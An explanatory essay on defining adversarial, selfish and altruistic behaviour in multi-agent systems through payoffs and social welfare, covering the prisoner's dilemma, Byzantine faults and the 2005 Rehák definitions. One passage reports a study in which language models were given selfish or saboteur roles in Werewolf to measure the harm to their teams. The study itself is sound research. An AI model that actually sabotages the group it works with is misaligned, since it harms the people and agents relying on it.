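# Defining Adversarial and Altruistic Behaviour by Utility and Social Welfare

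## Agents, payoffs and social welfare

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, robots or people acting in the same environment, whose actions affect one another's outcomes. In ordinary speech, an agent is adversarial if it harms the others and altruistic if it helps them while leaving itself worse off. Game theory and welfare economics can make these words exact by assigning one number to what each agent gets from an outcome and another to how well the group does. The practical aim is to tell whether a program that makes things worse for the others in a shared system is hostile, selfish or mistaken.

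*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service, as an example of harm that nobody wanted. But the service's logs might look the same if a rival had sent the agent to knock the service offline, or if the agent's owner knew about the overload and did not mind so long as the prices came in.

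Designers of open systems have the most reason to want exact definitions of adversarial and altruistic behaviour. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, in *Developing an Integrated Trust and Reputation Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, call a system open when agents can join and leave at any time and have owners with different aims. They conclude that the agents are likely to be unreliable and self-interested, and that no central authority can control them all. The designer cannot simply read and repair a troublesome agent's code, and has to rely on norms, penalties and reputation scores. In 2005 Rehák, Pěchouček and Tožička, in *Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems*, pointed out that most such tools assume agents can recognise undesirable behaviour in every context. The remedy also depends on the cause of the behaviour. A faulty agent needs repair, while a charge may be enough to discourage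 a selfish agent but will not always stop a hostile one. Rehák and colleagues also warn that an agent which gives up a good position to move the whole system to a better one may look adversarial to agents that cannot foresee the benefit.

The result of a game often doesn't show whether a player was selfish or adversarial. In *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026), language models played Werewolf, a party game in which a village team of six tries to vote out two hidden werewolves before the werewolves equal them in number. In each test, the researchers made one player loyal (help its own team), selfish (stay alive regardless of what happens to the team) or a saboteur (make the other side win). One village player is the doctor, who can shield one player each night. With the Llama 3.3 model, the village won 67% of games with a loyal doctor, 40% with a selfish one and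 30% with a saboteur. Each figure comes from 30 games, which is too few to tell 40% from 30%, so a village that kept losing could not have learned from its results whether its doctor was selfish or a saboteur. The two did differ in how often they shielded themselves, but the doctor chooses whom to shield in secret. With the Qwen 3.5 model, the selfish doctor shielded itself 38% of the time and the saboteur 17%.

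### The vocabulary of games

An agent here is anything that chooses among actions. Suppose two programs, A and B, belong to different owners and share one network link. When the link is congested, each program has two possible actions, which are to back off or to keep sending at full rate. An outcome is the combined result of all the agents' actions, such as "A keeps sending and B backs off". A's payoff is what A gets for itself from an outcome, which in this example is the value to its owner of the data that gets through. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. A's might assign 5 to the outcome where A keeps sending and B backs off, and 0 to the one where A backs off and B keeps sending.

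These pieces make up a normal-form game. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, section *14.2 Representations of Games*, defines one as a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent and a utility function for each agent. The agents choose their actions simultaneously, and the game then ends. An "action" may also be a strategy (a plan for every contingency) or the controller that runs the agent. Two owners who each pick a program and leave it running for months are therefore also playing a normal-form game, with a very large number of actions.

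The link-sharing example becomes a prisoner's dilemma with the following payoffs. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and its name comes from a later story about two suspects questioned separately. Backing off is called cooperating, and the other move is called defecting. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates (backs off) | B defects (full rate) |
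|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates (backs off)** | 3, 3 (total 6) | 0, 5 (total 5) |
| **A defects (full rate)** | 5, 0 (total 5) | 1, 1 (total 2) |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore defect, and each gets 1. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. The two outcomes in which only one agent defects are not equilibria either, because the cooperating agent can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting.

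An outcome is Pareto optimal when no available outcome makes someone better off and no one worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, since both programs would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. The other three outcomes are Pareto optimal, including the two in which one program gets 5 and the other gets 0, because any change would leave the program with 5 worse off. An outcome can therefore be Pareto optimal even when one program exploits the other. The prisoner's dilemma is peculiar in that its only equilibrium is also its only outcome that is not Pareto optimal.

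Ranking the remaining cells requires a measure of social welfare, a single number for how well the group does. The usual choice is the sum of the agents' payoffs, W = u_A + u_B + .... Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006), in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, note that work on multi-agent systems usually takes this measure for granted, although adding payoffs assumes that a unit of payoff is worth the same whoever receives it. In the example, welfare is 6 when both agents cooperate, 5 when exactly one does and 2 when neither does.

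The sum of the agents' utilities can decide cases that Pareto optimality leaves open. Endriss's lecture slides *Social Choice and Welfare* (2006) compare an agreement that gives two agents 2 and 4 with another that gives them 8 and 3. Each agent prefers a different agreement, so neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, but the second has the higher total, 11 rather than 6.

Mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma only because 3 plus 3 is more than 5 plus 0. Some definitions of the game require this condition. If the lone defector got 7 instead of 5, each program would still do better by defecting, but the total payoff would be highest when one program exploited the other.

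### How far interests agree

In a constant-sum game, the players' total payoff is the same in every outcome. If that total is zero, the game is called zero-sum. Rock–paper–scissors is zero-sum because the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both players 0. Whatever one player gains the other loses, so no choice can raise or lower social welfare.

A common-payoff game gives all agents the same payoff in every outcome. For example, two drivers who meet on a road without traffic rules each get 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) stress that the agents' preferences must be identical, not just symmetric. Two agents that each want a prize only one can win have symmetric preferences, but their interests conflict. They would have a common payoff if they were on a team that won or lost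 together.

Even then, agents can fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving protocols, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. In simulated scenes together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Neither model stood to gain from blocking the road in those runs, so "mistaken" is the only possible answer to the opening question that fits.

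Most interactions between agents fall between full cooperation and full competition. Poole and Mackworth, in the section *14.1 Multiagent Framework*, give the example of two neighbouring shops that both want a clean and inviting street but compete for customers, and may not care how the other arranges its shelves. Such games are called mixed-motive, and the prisoner's dilemma is one of them. Hammond and colleagues use the word "conflict" for any outcome of a mixed-motive game that is not Pareto optimal. Under this definition, two programs that both send at full rate are in conflict, though each may only be trying to get its own data through.

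An agent's payoff is what it gets for itself from an outcome, before counting any concern for others. Its effective utility is what its choices maximise, including any weight it puts on other agents' payoffs. The second quantity is needed because payoff alone doesn't show whether an agent aims to look after only its own data.

Payoff and utility need separate terms because game theorists often use "utility" for both. Poole and Mackworth intend an agent's utility to cover everything the agent is interested in, including fairness and altruism. That convention is sensible for predicting behaviour, but under it an altruist maximises its own utility just as an egoist does, which makes self-sacrifice hard to describe. If payoff is a separate quantity, self-sacrifice can be described as accepting a lower payoff to help another agent. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026),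 a survey of game theory for language-model agents, similarly gives each agent in a mixed-motive system a private payoff and a share in a team payoff, with a parameter that sets the balance between them.

### Act, preference, intention and effect

People who call an agent adversarial or altruistic may mean any of four things, and the link-sharing programs show how much these can differ.

The word "adversarial" may describe an act, meaning a choice compared with the other choices the agent had. If B backs off, A gains 2 by sending at full rate instead of backing off, and B loses 3. If B is already sending at full rate, A gains only 1 from the same choice, and B loses 4. Rehák and colleagues apply the word first to acts, roughly those that seriously harm the group for little or no gain to the actor.

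They may instead mean a preference. One owner might build A to get as much data through as possible, and another might build it to keep B's data from getting through. Both versions send at full rate in the game above, so the payoffs are the same. If the network operator charges 3 for sending at full rate, a program that maximises its own payoff will back off. Sending at full rate now brings 2 instead of 5 when B backs off, and −2 instead of 1 when B doesn't, while backing off still brings 3 or 0. A program built to block B's data may keep sending at full rate despite the charge.

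Intention is narrower than preference, because it belongs to a particular act and depends on what the agent knew at the time. If A keeps sending because a faulty sensor reports an empty link, it does the same harm as a defector without knowing it. For Rehák and colleagues, an adversarial act is intentional only if the agent knew of a less harmful alternative, given what it expected the others to do. Chocron and colleagues define intention by the operator's purpose, so harm is intentional when a malicious operator deployed the agent to cause it. The two tests can classify the same act differently. If a malicious operator orders an agent to flood a server, and the agent does not know the flood will do damage, the harm is intentional under Chocron and colleagues' test, but the act is at most unintentionally adversarial under Rehák and colleagues' test.

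Finally, an agent's effect on the group depends as much on the other agents as on the agent under suspicion. A's decision to send at full rate lowers total payoff by 1 if B backs off and by 3 if B does not. A hostile aim also doesn't guarantee a bad effect. When Fauchard and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 play an ordinary villager with the goal of making the werewolves win, the village still won 33% of its games. A villager whose only goal was survival did no measurable damage (the village won 73% of games, against 70% with a loyal villager). An agent can also help the group without aiming to. If A's faulty sensor always reports congestion, A will back off while B sends at full rate. A loses 1, B gains 4, and total payoff rises from 2 to 5, although A's code gives no weight to B's payoff.

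## What computer scientists meant by an adversary before 2005

Computer scientists already used the word "adversary" in several technical senses when Rehák and colleagues proposed theirs. The simplest comes from programs that play board games. Chess and Go are zero-sum, so a program can assume, as minimax search does, that its opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose one move is worth 5 or −2 to the program, depending on the reply, and another is worth 1 or 2. The program chooses the second move, because the opponent would answer the first with the reply worth −2.

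Minimax programs played strong chess in the 1990s but weak Go, which has far too many sequences of moves to search. *Adversarial Planning in Complex Domains* (Willmott, Bundy and colleagues, 1998) describes GOBI, a planning system that tackled Go problems by breaking each player's goals down into smaller tasks. *Applying adversarial planning techniques to Go* (Willmott, Richardson and colleagues, 2001) presents this approach as an alternative for games where searching through moves works poorly. Most planning research at the time assumed a benign world containing only cooperative agents, and Go was an obvious place to drop that assumption. The work only needed to define an adversary as a player with opposite goals, because a program given its opponent's goals can work out which of its own plans the opponent will try to stop.

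Designers of fault-tolerant systems can't assume even that much about a misbehaving machine. They want a network to keep working when some of its machines go wrong. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, describe the traditional approach as dividing the machines into "good guys" and "bad guys" and guaranteeing the result as long as the bad ones make up less than some fraction of the total, such as a third or a half. A machine that may do anything at all is usually called Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them may be traitors.

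A case with three generals shows why the limit is one third. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. The first lieutenant receives "attack" from the commander, but hears from the second lieutenant that the commander said "retreat". Either the commander sent two different orders or the second lieutenant is lying. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he cannot tell which of them is the traitor. With a third lieutenant and still only one traitor, the loyal lieutenants can agree on an order by majority vote. Signatures that nobody can forge relax the limit. The argument does not depend on the traitor's motive, so it applies equally to a spy and to a machine with a broken memory chip.

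### Adversaries that payments cannot reach

In *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2001), Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen pointed out that protocol designers had always assumed that computers act as instructed unless they are faulty or malicious. This assumption leaves out computers that work correctly but serve their owners' interests instead of the designer's. Economists had a theory for such agents called mechanism design, which is the choice of rules and payments under which each agent does best for itself by doing what the designer wants. For example, if the highest bidder in a sealed-bid auction wins but pays only the second-highest bid, no bidder gains by misstating what the item is worth to them. Parkes, a computer scientist who works on such mechanisms, adapted a comparison from Joan Feigenbaum in which agents in traditional computer science are cooperative and sometimes adversarial, while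 agents in microeconomics are self-interested.

The combined traditions did not account for some agents, which Feigenbaum and Scott Shenker called "adversarial" in a 2002 paper. According to Rehák and colleagues, Feigenbaum and Shenker defined an adversarial entity as one whose goals no utility function can describe, and assumed such entities to be irrational. Rehák and colleagues thought this was partly reasonable. An agent's goals may be impossible to identify while a system is running normally, because they make sense only over a longer time, or across more of its owner's activities, than the other agents can observe.

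Mechanism design stops working roughly where this definition begins to apply, because a payment can influence only an agent that wants it. In *When Selfish Meets Evil*, Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer similarly describe Byzantine players as responding to neither rules nor financial incentives. They add that often the only remedy is to keep such players out or limit their number.

Taken literally, though, the 2002 definition leaves out some plainly hostile agents. The link-sharing program built only to block B's data has a simple utility function, the negative of B's payoff, but no charge will stop it. "Goals that no available payment can change" would have been more accurate than "goals that no utility function describes".

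### Benevolent agents

Researchers also disagreed about friendly agents. In distributed artificial intelligence, the forerunner of today's work on multi-agent systems, they usually assumed that all agents had the same or at least compatible goals. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1984), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, named this the benevolent agent assumption and rejected it. For example, two automated secretaries arranging a meeting represent owners with different wishes, and vehicles from two allied battalions may have different errands. Even enemies may both gain by delaying a fight.

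Rosenschein and Genesereth replaced shared goals with the payoff matrix of game theory and let agents make binding promises. One of their games has the following payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 5 | 0, 1 |

The row player does better with Top whatever the column player does. A column player who foresees this picks Right, so each gets 2. Bottom and Left would give them 3 and 5, but without a promise the row player would switch to Top and take 4. In Rosenschein and Genesereth's procedure, each agent submits a list of outcomes that it would accept, and an outcome on both lists can become a binding deal. If both agents list Bottom and Left, both are better off, although neither cares what the other gets. (They may fail to agree, since the row player can also reasonably hold out for its 4.)

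They did not separately define a hostile agent. Where they allowed for malevolent opponents, they assumed those opponents could make any move, much as in Byzantine fault tolerance.

Other researchers defined benevolence differently. Mohamed and Huhns, in *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, found that some, like Rosenschein and Genesereth, required agents to have common or compatible goals, while others called an agent benevolent if it accepted every request for help. Durfee and colleagues argued in 1987 that agents with shared goals are really selfish, because each acts only to achieve the goals as it interprets them. Cristiano Castelfranchi objected that agents that help everybody are neither autonomous nor rational.

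Mohamed and Huhns defined benevolence in a way meant to avoid the second objection. A benevolent agent helps without being told to, for the good of its society and with no immediate reward, and its help neither advances nor blocks the goal it is pursuing at the time. Their example is a driver who stops to drag a mattress off the road but would drive on if a passenger were having a heart attack.

"Altruistic" acquired a technical meaning in fault tolerance. In the BAR (Byzantine, altruistic, rational) model, altruistic machines follow the protocol whether or not doing so benefits them. Abraham and colleagues remark that "obedient" would be a better word, since these machines do what they are asked and need not be acting to increase anyone's well-being.

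### The complaint about incompatible definitions

Rehák and colleagues complained that most existing definitions of adversarial behaviour were mutually exclusive, and that the confusion had kept researchers from consolidating what they knew. The two definitions they discuss in detail do exclude each other. A Go player who wants to win is an adversary if the test is having opposite goals, but not in Feigenbaum and Shenker's sense, because the player has an obvious utility function. The complaint does not apply to the Byzantine adversary, which Rehák and colleagues do not discuss, because a Byzantine machine may do anything, including what a Go opponent or an irrational agent would do.

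They gave four reasons why "opposite goals" would not do for open systems:

- agents are not always adversarial, and at least some of their goals are common
- agents communicate by other means than their actions
- each agent has only partial knowledge, and some know more than others
- agents deliberate, so they may be adversarial only for a time or over particular issues

Of these reasons, shared goals and limited disputes count most against the definition. Two firms' delivery robots may compete for a charging point in the morning and exchange traffic reports in the afternoon, so their goals are opposed only in the morning. Partial knowledge is a weaker reason, because two poker players have opposite goals even though they can't see each other's cards. It shows only that Go, where both players see the whole board, is a poor model of an open system. The point about communication depends on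 the one about shared goals. When two agents' goals are exactly opposed, neither has any reason to believe the other, so agents that benefit from talking must share some interest.

Fault-tolerance research did not need to give the adversary a motive. A protocol that works against every possible behaviour also works against hostile behaviour, so nobody has to decide which machines are hostile. If the protocol's designers had assumed that faulty machines act to harm the group, their guarantees would not have covered machines that were merely broken.

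Problems arise when the good machines are self-interested as well. Abraham and colleagues consider a protocol in which sending a message slightly lowers the sender's utility. They look for an equilibrium in which no rational player can gain by deviating, whatever a single "strange" player does. Suppose player i sends the first message to player j. If j is the strange player and never communicates, i would have done better not to send it. So however many players there are, the guarantee can hold only if nobody sends any messages.

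One solution is to make an assumption about how Byzantine players behave. Aiyer and colleagues, whose work Abraham and colleagues review, assumed that Byzantine players respond to any strategy of the rational players with whatever lowers the rational players' payoff most. This assumption let them design a cooperative backup service in which no rational player gains by deviating alone, provided that fewer than a third of the machines are Byzantine. Their adversary in effect has a motive that can be stated in terms of payoffs.

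### Earlier work with utilities and welfare

Research on multi-agent systems also used utilities and social welfare before 2005. Hogg and Jennings report in *Variable Sociability in Agent-Based Decision Making* that Brainov classified agents by their attitude to others in 1999. Brainov's altruistic agents consider other agents when making decisions, self-interested agents never do, and envious agents consider them in a negative sense. The envious agent comes close to the everyday idea of an adversary. Rehák and colleagues called this classification similar to their own, but objected that Brainov had studied how types of agent interact and had not defined types of behaviour.

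Hogg and Jennings turned such attitudes into a formula for choosing actions. Agent i gives each action a the score

V_i(a) = w_self · u_i(a) + w_soc · Σ u′_k(a),

where u_i is the agent's own payoff, u′_k is its estimate of agent k's payoff, and the sum runs over all the other agents. The agent then takes the action with the highest score, so V_i is its effective utility. A selfish agent has weights of 1 for itself and 0 for the others, and a selfless agent has 0 and 1. A balanced agent gives both the same weight, so it maximises social welfare as far as it can estimate it. Hogg and Jennings also tried two attitudes in between, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 one way or the other.

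Hogg and Jennings tested the formula in Phoenix, a simulation of firefighting in a park. Six "firebosses" each protected one region with one, two or three bulldozers, and could ask each other for loans. The less land a region lost to fire, the higher its fireboss's payoff, and the land lost in the whole park measured how well the group did. They averaged the results over 12 runs, each with between two and six fires.

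When all the firebosses had the same attitude, balanced groups did best. Selfish firebosses did badly when bulldozers were scarce, partly because they wasted time asking to borrow from others who never lent. Selfless firebosses did better than selfish ones, but worse than balanced ones because they passed up bulldozers that their neighbours could have spared.

Hogg and Jennings then made a quarter, half or three quarters of the firebosses selfish. Groups whose other members were balanced did steadily worse as the selfish share rose. Groups whose other members were selfless improved at first, because the selfless members lent bulldozers to the few selfish ones who asked, and the machines ended up where they were more useful. With more selfish members there were fewer willing lenders, and performance fell again. The results come from one simulated park, so the ranking of the attitudes may not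 hold elsewhere.

None of the five attitudes puts a negative weight on other agents' payoffs, so the experiments contained no adversaries. The formula could have represented them, since a negative w_soc would describe Brainov's envious agent.

Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby (2008), in *Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents*, ruled out any social welfare function imposed from outside, arguing that maximising one violates the agents' autonomy. In their model, a group's preferences must emerge from its members' interactions.

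### A definition by beliefs and intentions

Two years after the 2005 definition, Zuckerman, Kraus and colleagues (2007), in *An Adversarial Environment Model for Bounded Rational Agents in Zero-Sum Interactions*, took a different route. Rosenschein, who had helped to name the benevolent agent assumption, was one of the authors. They started from theories of teamwork that describe agents by what they believe and intend, and wrote a counterpart for conflict. An agent is in an adversarial environment if it meets four conditions:

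- it intends to achieve its own goal
- it believes that its goal and each adversary's goal are in full conflict, meaning that only one of them can be achieved
- it believes that each adversary intends to achieve the conflicting goal
- it has at least some beliefs about what each adversary is like, such as its weaknesses or strategy

Zuckerman and colleagues give the example of a parent and child playing Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. The child wants to win and believes that the parent does too, so the game is adversarial for the child. If the parent only wants the child to enjoy the game or practise thinking ahead, it is not adversarial for the parent. A payoff table that recorded only wins and losses would not show this difference. But all four conditions concern the agent's own state of mind, so an agent can be in an adversarial environment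 because of a mistaken belief, as the child is in this case. The conditions also include no measure of harm, so they do not distinguish damaging acts from harmless ones.

They wanted to build agents that play well, and they added rules of behaviour to the definition. Under one rule, an agent should consider blocking an adversary's promising move even if the block does nothing for the agent's own plans. In 123 Connect Four games that people played by email, the second player made at least one such block in 83% of games. Second players averaged 2.8 blocks in the games they lost and 1.5 in those they won, probably because a losing player has more threats to block. Blocking an opponent is ordinary self-interest in a game with only one winner, whereas in the 2005 definition "adversarial" applies only to behaviour that harms the group as a whole.

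The model covers only zero-sum settings in which every agent is an adversary of every other, but Zuckerman and colleagues still had to allow alliances among three or more players. In the board game Risk, where only one player can conquer the world, two weaker players may agree to a ceasefire while they attack a stronger one. Rehák and colleagues' point about limited disputes therefore holds even in some games that only one player can win.

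Zuckerman and colleagues described their model as, to their knowledge, the first formal model of explicitly adversarial environments, and did not mention the 2005 definition in their review of related work. They later renamed the model the Adversarial Activity model. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Adversarial Activity Model*, Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein again observed that competitive relationships had received very little formal treatment in terms of belief, desire and intention. The journal version, *The adversarial activity model for bounded rational agents* (2012), opens with much the same observation. As late as 2012, researchers who wanted a formal account of adversaries were still starting from separate literatures, which supports the complaint that knowledge of the subject remained scattered.

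Rehák and colleagues were less right to suggest that earlier definitions lacked a sound basis. Fault tolerance did not need a basis in economics, and Brainov had already brought in preferences and welfare, as had Hogg and Jennings. The earlier work mainly lacked a test for single acts. The operator of a shared link can see traffic and perhaps its effects, but not the weights in a program's utility function, so the operator has to judge the traffic by how much it harmed other users and benefited the sender.

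## Adversarial action as a needless loss of social welfare

Rehák and colleagues based their test for single acts on the idea, from the study of war and crime, that people who fight over something usually destroy part of its value. An agent that only takes a larger share from others leaves the total payoff unchanged, whereas an adversarial agent, in the 2005 sense, reduces the total and gains little or nothing.

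### The premise that conflict wastes value

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, considers two states bargaining over $100. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. On average, fighting is worth $30 to each state (half of $100, less the $20), so both prefer any split in which each gets more than $30. Fighting reduces their combined total from $100 to $60. Fearon therefore describes war as inefficient ex post, meaning that once it is over, both sides would have been better off with the same settlement and without the cost of fighting.

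The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Scale the prize to 1, let p be A's chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B be the damage a war would do to each state. If both states are risk-neutral, A prefers peace whenever its share is more than p − c_A, and B prefers peace whenever A's share is less than p + c_B. Both states therefore prefer any settlement between these bounds to war. The width of this range is c_A + c_B, the total value the war would destroy.

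Rational states may still fight. Each may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or may expect the other to break any agreement. If both are sure they would win, each values war at $80, so no split of $100 can satisfy both. Fearon also allows that some prizes cannot be divided, though he finds this explanation less convincing. Rehák and colleagues expect several of the same difficulties among software agents, which also have private information and reasons to misrepresent it.

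Fearon wanted to explain wars, not to assign blame for the waste. The two states lose $40 because they failed to agree, and the example doesn't show which was at fault. Rehák and colleagues wanted to trace such a loss to one agent's act, which goes beyond the theory they borrowed.

Rehák and colleagues' other main source, Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), does deal with one party's acts. Becker measures the net damage from a criminal activity as D = H − G, where H is the harm to the rest of society and G is the gain to the offenders. He argues that theft does net damage even though the thief gains what the victim loses, because thieves also use up time and equipment and run risks. If anyone can take up stealing, people will do so until these costs roughly equal the value of the loot, so the victims' losses are a fair first estimate of the real waste. Society also pays for police, courts,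 prisons and burglar alarms, which in the United States cost about $6 billion in 1965, on top of some $15 billion for the crimes themselves. Rehák and colleagues apply this point about protection to multi-agent systems, where trust models and other safeguards also consume computing power.

Rehák and colleagues report that, in the economics of crime, the criminal gains less than society loses. Becker assumes this for most of his article but drops the assumption when discussing fines. If the fine for an offence equals the harm it does, people will still commit offences that are worth more to them than the fine, and society is better off letting them. An act can therefore break a rule without being wasteful, as may be the case when a driver speeds to get a patient to hospital.

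According to Rehák and colleagues, *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (Posner and Sykes, 2005) treats aggression as starting a war that leaves society worse off overall, and assumes that the aggressor expects to profit. But Posner and Sykes also argue that the law should perhaps allow some pre-emptive attacks on "rogue" states, so the state that strikes first is not always the aggressor in this sense.

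Other economists define conflict by how the parties' efforts combine. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) defines it as an interaction in which the parties spend resources that work against each other, as armies, lobbyists and opposing lawyers do. Conflict in this sense need not be wasteful. Two football teams work against each other, but their efforts improve the match for the spectators. Skaperdas and Vaidya reserve the term "pure conflict" for struggles that don't benefit outsiders. The 2005 definition doesn't require opposing efforts, so an agent that carelessly wipes a shared disk can satisfy it without having an opponent.

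### The definitions in symbols

Rehák and colleagues consider a game in which all agents move once, at the same time, and total payoff can vary. Write a for A's action, b for the actions of everyone else, u_A(a, b) for A's payoff and W(a, b) for social welfare. Each definition keeps b fixed and compares a with the other actions open to A, written a′:

- a is cooperative if W(a, b) ≥ W(a′, b) for every a′
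- a is self-interested if u_A(a, b) ≥ u_A(a′, b) for every a′
- a is competitive if it gives A the highest payoff among the actions that do not lower W
- a is adversarial if, for some a′, W(a, b) ≪ W(a′, b) and u_A(a, b) ≲ u_A(a′, b)

Here ≪ means "much less than" and ≲ means "less than or about equal to". So an act is adversarial if A had an alternative that was much better for the group and not much worse for A.

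Suppose A has to back up its owner's files over a shared server, and the other users' actions are fixed. The payoffs might be as follows.

| A's action | A's payoff | Others' payoff | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Backup at night | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Backup in the evening | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Backup at midday | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Two backups at midday | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The night backup is cooperative, because it gives the highest welfare. The midday backup is self-interested, because it gives A the most. The evening backup is competitive if welfare must not fall below 16, the level without any backup. The 2005 paper does not specify the welfare level a competitive action must preserve. *Advanced Agent Methods in an Adversarial Environment* (Pěchouček, 2005), the final report of the US Air Force project that funded the research, sets it at the welfare the group would have if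 A did nothing or were absent.

Running two backups at midday is plainly adversarial. Running one at night would have given A 4 instead of 3 and raised welfare from 3 to 20. The single midday backup is harder to judge. It gives A 1 more than the evening backup but leaves the group 7 worse off, so whether it is adversarial depends on whether a difference of 1 in A's payoff still counts as "about equal".

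Rehák and colleagues call an adversarial action rational if it is also self-interested, and irrational if it is not. The two midday backups are irrationally adversarial, and the single one is rationally adversarial if it is adversarial at all. A self-interested action never gives the actor less than an alternative would, so it can be adversarial only if the two payoffs are tied or the definition allows the actor a small profit. Which actions count as rationally adversarial therefore depends almost entirely on how much profit the word "about" in the definition allows.

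"Irrational" here means only that the agent got less for itself than it could have. A program built to disrupt the server may run two backups at midday because that does the most damage, which is rational given its aim.

Such a program also shows why the definition needs payoff instead of effective utility. Rehák and colleagues define an agent's utility as the value it places on a state of the world. Suppose the program values the disruption itself at 10, in addition to the 3 it gets from the backups. Its utility is then 13, compared with 4 for a backup at night, so it has a strong incentive and its action is no longer adversarial. If the definition is read literally, the agents that most enjoy doing harm would not count as adversarial. (Fearon makes a similar exception for states that enjoy fighting, since war is not clearly wasteful for them.) Leaving enjoyment of harm out of both the actor's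 payoff and social welfare solves the problem.

The definition does not require agents to make large sacrifices. If the night backup had given A only 1, refusing it would not by itself have made A adversarial towards the group. An agent with no alternative cannot be adversarial. Rehák and colleagues also want each payoff to include what an agent can expect later, such as the effects of a damaged reputation. This can change whether an act counts as adversarial, because an agent that others will punish gains less from doing harm.

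"Defining Adversarial and Altruistic Behaviour by Utility and Social Welfare" plots types of action on a chart, with the actor's payoff on one axis and social welfare on the other. An action that sharply lowers welfare is self-interested if the actor gains a lot, rationally adversarial if the actor's payoff barely changes, and irrationally adversarial if the actor loses. An actor that gains without lowering welfare is competitive, and one that gives up a lot to raise welfare is a "pure altruist". According to the paper, real actions are usually mixtures. For example, the evening backup creates a little value and also moves some from the other users to A.

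The main example from Rehák and colleagues concerns coalitions. Suppose three hauliers who share contracts earn 30 in total, and a fourth earns 4 alone. If the fourth joins, still earns 4, and brings the total for all four down to 22, joining is rationally adversarial. If it instead ends up with 3, joining is irrationally adversarial. For short-lived coalitions, they treat an adversarial action and an adversarial agent as the same thing. Elsewhere they call an agent adversarial after a single adversarial act.

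Pěchouček adds an example with two drones on a collision course. Either drone can turn aside, or both can. The smaller drone, A, can do so more cheaply, and turning together costs each drone less than turning alone but costs more in total. Say that turning alone costs A 4 and B 6, and that turning together costs them 3 and 5. From best to worst, A would rank the outcomes as follows:

| A's attitude | A's ranking |
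|---|---|
| Cooperative | A turns, B turns, both turn, collision |
| Competitive | B turns, A turns, both turn, collision |
| Self-interested | B turns, both turn, A turns, collision |
| Adversarial | B turns, collision, then any outcome in which A turns |

The competitive drone would like B to turn, but if B won't, it prefers turning alone (total cost 4) to turning together (total cost 8). The self-interested drone prefers to share the work because that lowers its own cost by 1. The adversarial drone would rather crash than turn. In this example Pěchouček has moved from judging acts to judging preferences, but different preferences can lead to the same act. If B always turns, the adversarial and self-interested drones both fly straight on, so an observer can't tell them apart.

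### How much harm for how little gain

In the final report, Pěchouček first considers a broader definition, under which an action is adversarial if the agent deliberately chose it over another that was just as achievable and better for the group. He rejects this because it would cover every action that is not cooperative, including ordinary self-interest. His replacement keeps the condition that welfare falls sharply, and compares the fall with the actor's gain:

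W(a′, b) − W(a, b) ≫ u_A(a, b) − u_A(a′, b).

An act is now adversarial if it reduces the group's welfare by much more than the actor gains. In Becker's terms, where H is the harm to others and G is the offender's gain, welfare falls by H − G, so H − G must be much greater than G. For Becker, an offence does net damage whenever H exceeds G. If the actor's gain is positive, Pěchouček's definition requires others to lose much more than twice that gain. If "much greater" means at least five times as great, they must lose at least six times as much as the actor gains.

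Pěchouček then gives the 2005 wording as a paraphrase, but an act can be adversarial under one version and not the other. Suppose A raises its own payoff from 50 to 150 in a way that reduces the group's payoff by 10,000. The act is adversarial under the new test because the loss is a hundred times the gain. It is not adversarial under the 2005 test, because tripling its payoff gave A a strong incentive. Comparing loss with gain seems better, since it does not excuse an agent that does enormous harm for a large gain. But the 2005 wording is closer to the idea of harm without much motive, and the final report returns to it when defining intentional acts and adversarial agents.

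Either way, the definition doesn't specify how much counts as "much". The prisoner's dilemma shows how strongly the verdict depends on that threshold. In the link-sharing game, how much A gains and how much harm A does by defecting rather than cooperating depend on what B does.

| | A's gain | B's loss | Welfare loss | Loss divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B cooperates** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
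| **B defects** | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Defecting against a defector is more adversarial than exploiting a cooperator. If the threshold is a loss of twice the gain, A is adversarial when it defects against a defector but not when it exploits a cooperator. If the threshold is a loss of ten times the gain, A is never adversarial in this game. No threshold makes A adversarial only when it exploits a cooperator.

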